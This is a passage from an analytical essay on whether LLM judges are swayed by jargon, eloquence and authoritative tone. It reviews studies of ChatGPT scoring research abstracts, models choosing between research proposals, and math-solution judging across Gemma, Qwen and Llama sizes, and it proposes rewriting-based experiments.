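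None of this proves that difficult wording caused the higher scores. The formula counts syllables, so it treats "randomisation" and "utilisation" alike, although the first may indicate a better study and the second is usually a pompous word for "use". Abstracts with many technical terms may describe more demanding research. Kousha and Thelwall cite an earlier finding that ChatGPT gave higher scores to tourism research with complex statistics and lower scores to surveys. ChatGPT also had only the title and abstract, so it had more reason to rely on such clues than a reader of the whole article would.

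Citations are another way to check whether complex abstracts go with better research, since each article has its own count. In several biomedical and physical sciences, ChatGPT gave difficult abstracts higher scores, but their articles weren't cited more. Earlier studies, including one of 4.3 million papers, mostly found that articles with complex abstracts were cited more, so citations don't settle the question.

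Researchers could measure the effect of style alone by rewriting each abstract in plainer language, without changing the methods or findings, and scoring it again. Any consistent drop in score would be due to the change in style.

The study can't show whether the preference grows with capability, because it averaged the scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini. Calculating the correlations separately for each model would be an easy first step. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini would be most useful, because they are a larger and a smaller model of the same generation.

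### Choosing between research proposals

Newer judges do poorly on another kind of research evaluation, but the cause may not be style. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

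A judge that was swayed by impressive language would make errors like these, but so would one that couldn't predict which project would work or one that valued different things from the experts. To connect the errors with style, researchers would have to show that the models' wrong choices were usually the more technical or elaborate proposals.

The sample is also small. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about ten points, so even the best model in the first test was barely distinguishable from one that guessed. A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so only a score below about 40% would be good evidence that a model was biased towards the wrong proposal.

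### Wrong answers from strong models

If eloquence misleads judges, they should accept more errors from models that write well. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found a pattern like this in maths. Eight judges with 2 to 72 billion parameters each saw two solutions to a problem and decided whether both, one or neither was correct.

The researchers took pairs of solutions in which only one was right and compared the judges' accuracy with the gap in ability between the two models that wrote them. For the four judges they analysed in detail, this gap explained more than 78% of the variation in accuracy across pairs of models. Accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the stronger model was right, but was often below 20% when the weaker model was right.

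Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincingly, which misleads the judges. Two other explanations are plausible. A strong model tends to fail on hard problems, where the judge may well make the same mistake. And a weak model that gets a hard problem right may have used bad reasoning, especially on AQUA-RAT, a multiple-choice set where it can guess. A judge that read the reasoning carefully would then have good reason to distrust the right answer.

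The researchers also trained simple classifiers that predicted 70% to 75% of the verdicts from surface patterns, such as sequences of nouns and verbs. This correlation between style and verdicts doesn't show that style causes the verdicts. The patterns may reveal which model wrote a solution, and stronger models are right more often, so a classifier could predict even a perfect judge's verdicts better than chance. Always guessing the most common verdict might also do fairly well, since both solutions were right in many of the easier pairs.

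The results by size are more relevant to the trade hypothesis.

| Correct verdicts when exactly one answer was right | GSM8K | AQUA-RAT | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.8% | 24.1% | 22.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.1% | 54.4% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.3% | 44.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2% | 47.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.9% | 69.2% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.1% | 57.1% | 70.2% |
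| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3% | 52.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.2% | 66.4% | 71.9% |

In the Gemma and Qwen families, the largest judge was less accurate than the middle one on all three sets, while in the Llama family the larger judge was more accurate on every set. The largest Gemma and Qwen judges may have been more easily persuaded by well-written wrong solutions, or they may simply have been more lenient, since a judge could also fail by calling both solutions correct. Leniency may be enough to explain Qwen2.5-72B's results, because it was more lenient than the smaller Qwen models when grading factual answers against a reference.

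Rewriting would help here too. If one model rewrote both solutions in the same style and kept every step, including the error, the judges could no longer favour the stronger model's prose. Any remaining preference for its wrong answers would have to come from their content.

### Jargon, authority and size

The closest evidence suggests that bias toward jargon and an authoritative tone declines as judges become more capable. In JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark of twelve planted features, the strongest judges were much less sensitive than the weakest to technical details, citations of authorities and a confident tone. On LLMBar, where many wrong answers look better than the right ones, larger Qwen3 models were more accurate.

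Both benchmarks ask the judge to compare two answers, so a strong judge may resist polish only because it detects the gap in quality. Heilig's tests, the abstract scores and the pseudo-profound sentences all involved rating one text at a time, as did *Can You Trick the Grader?*, where larger judges were not reliably more resistant. The results may therefore conflict because the test formats differ, rather than because some features are crude and others subtle.

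None of these experiments varied only jargon or ornament across several sizes of one model family, using judges that had not been specially trained to resist it. It is therefore a conjecture that stronger judges favor sophisticated language more. The four-version design could test this with the Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. The test would need newly written texts of equal length and a question for which style is clearly irrelevant, such as whether an explanation is correct. If ornament affected larger judges more, that would support the conjecture. If the effect of ornament stayed the same while the effect of sense grew, larger judges would be better at recognizing sense but just as influenced by ornament.
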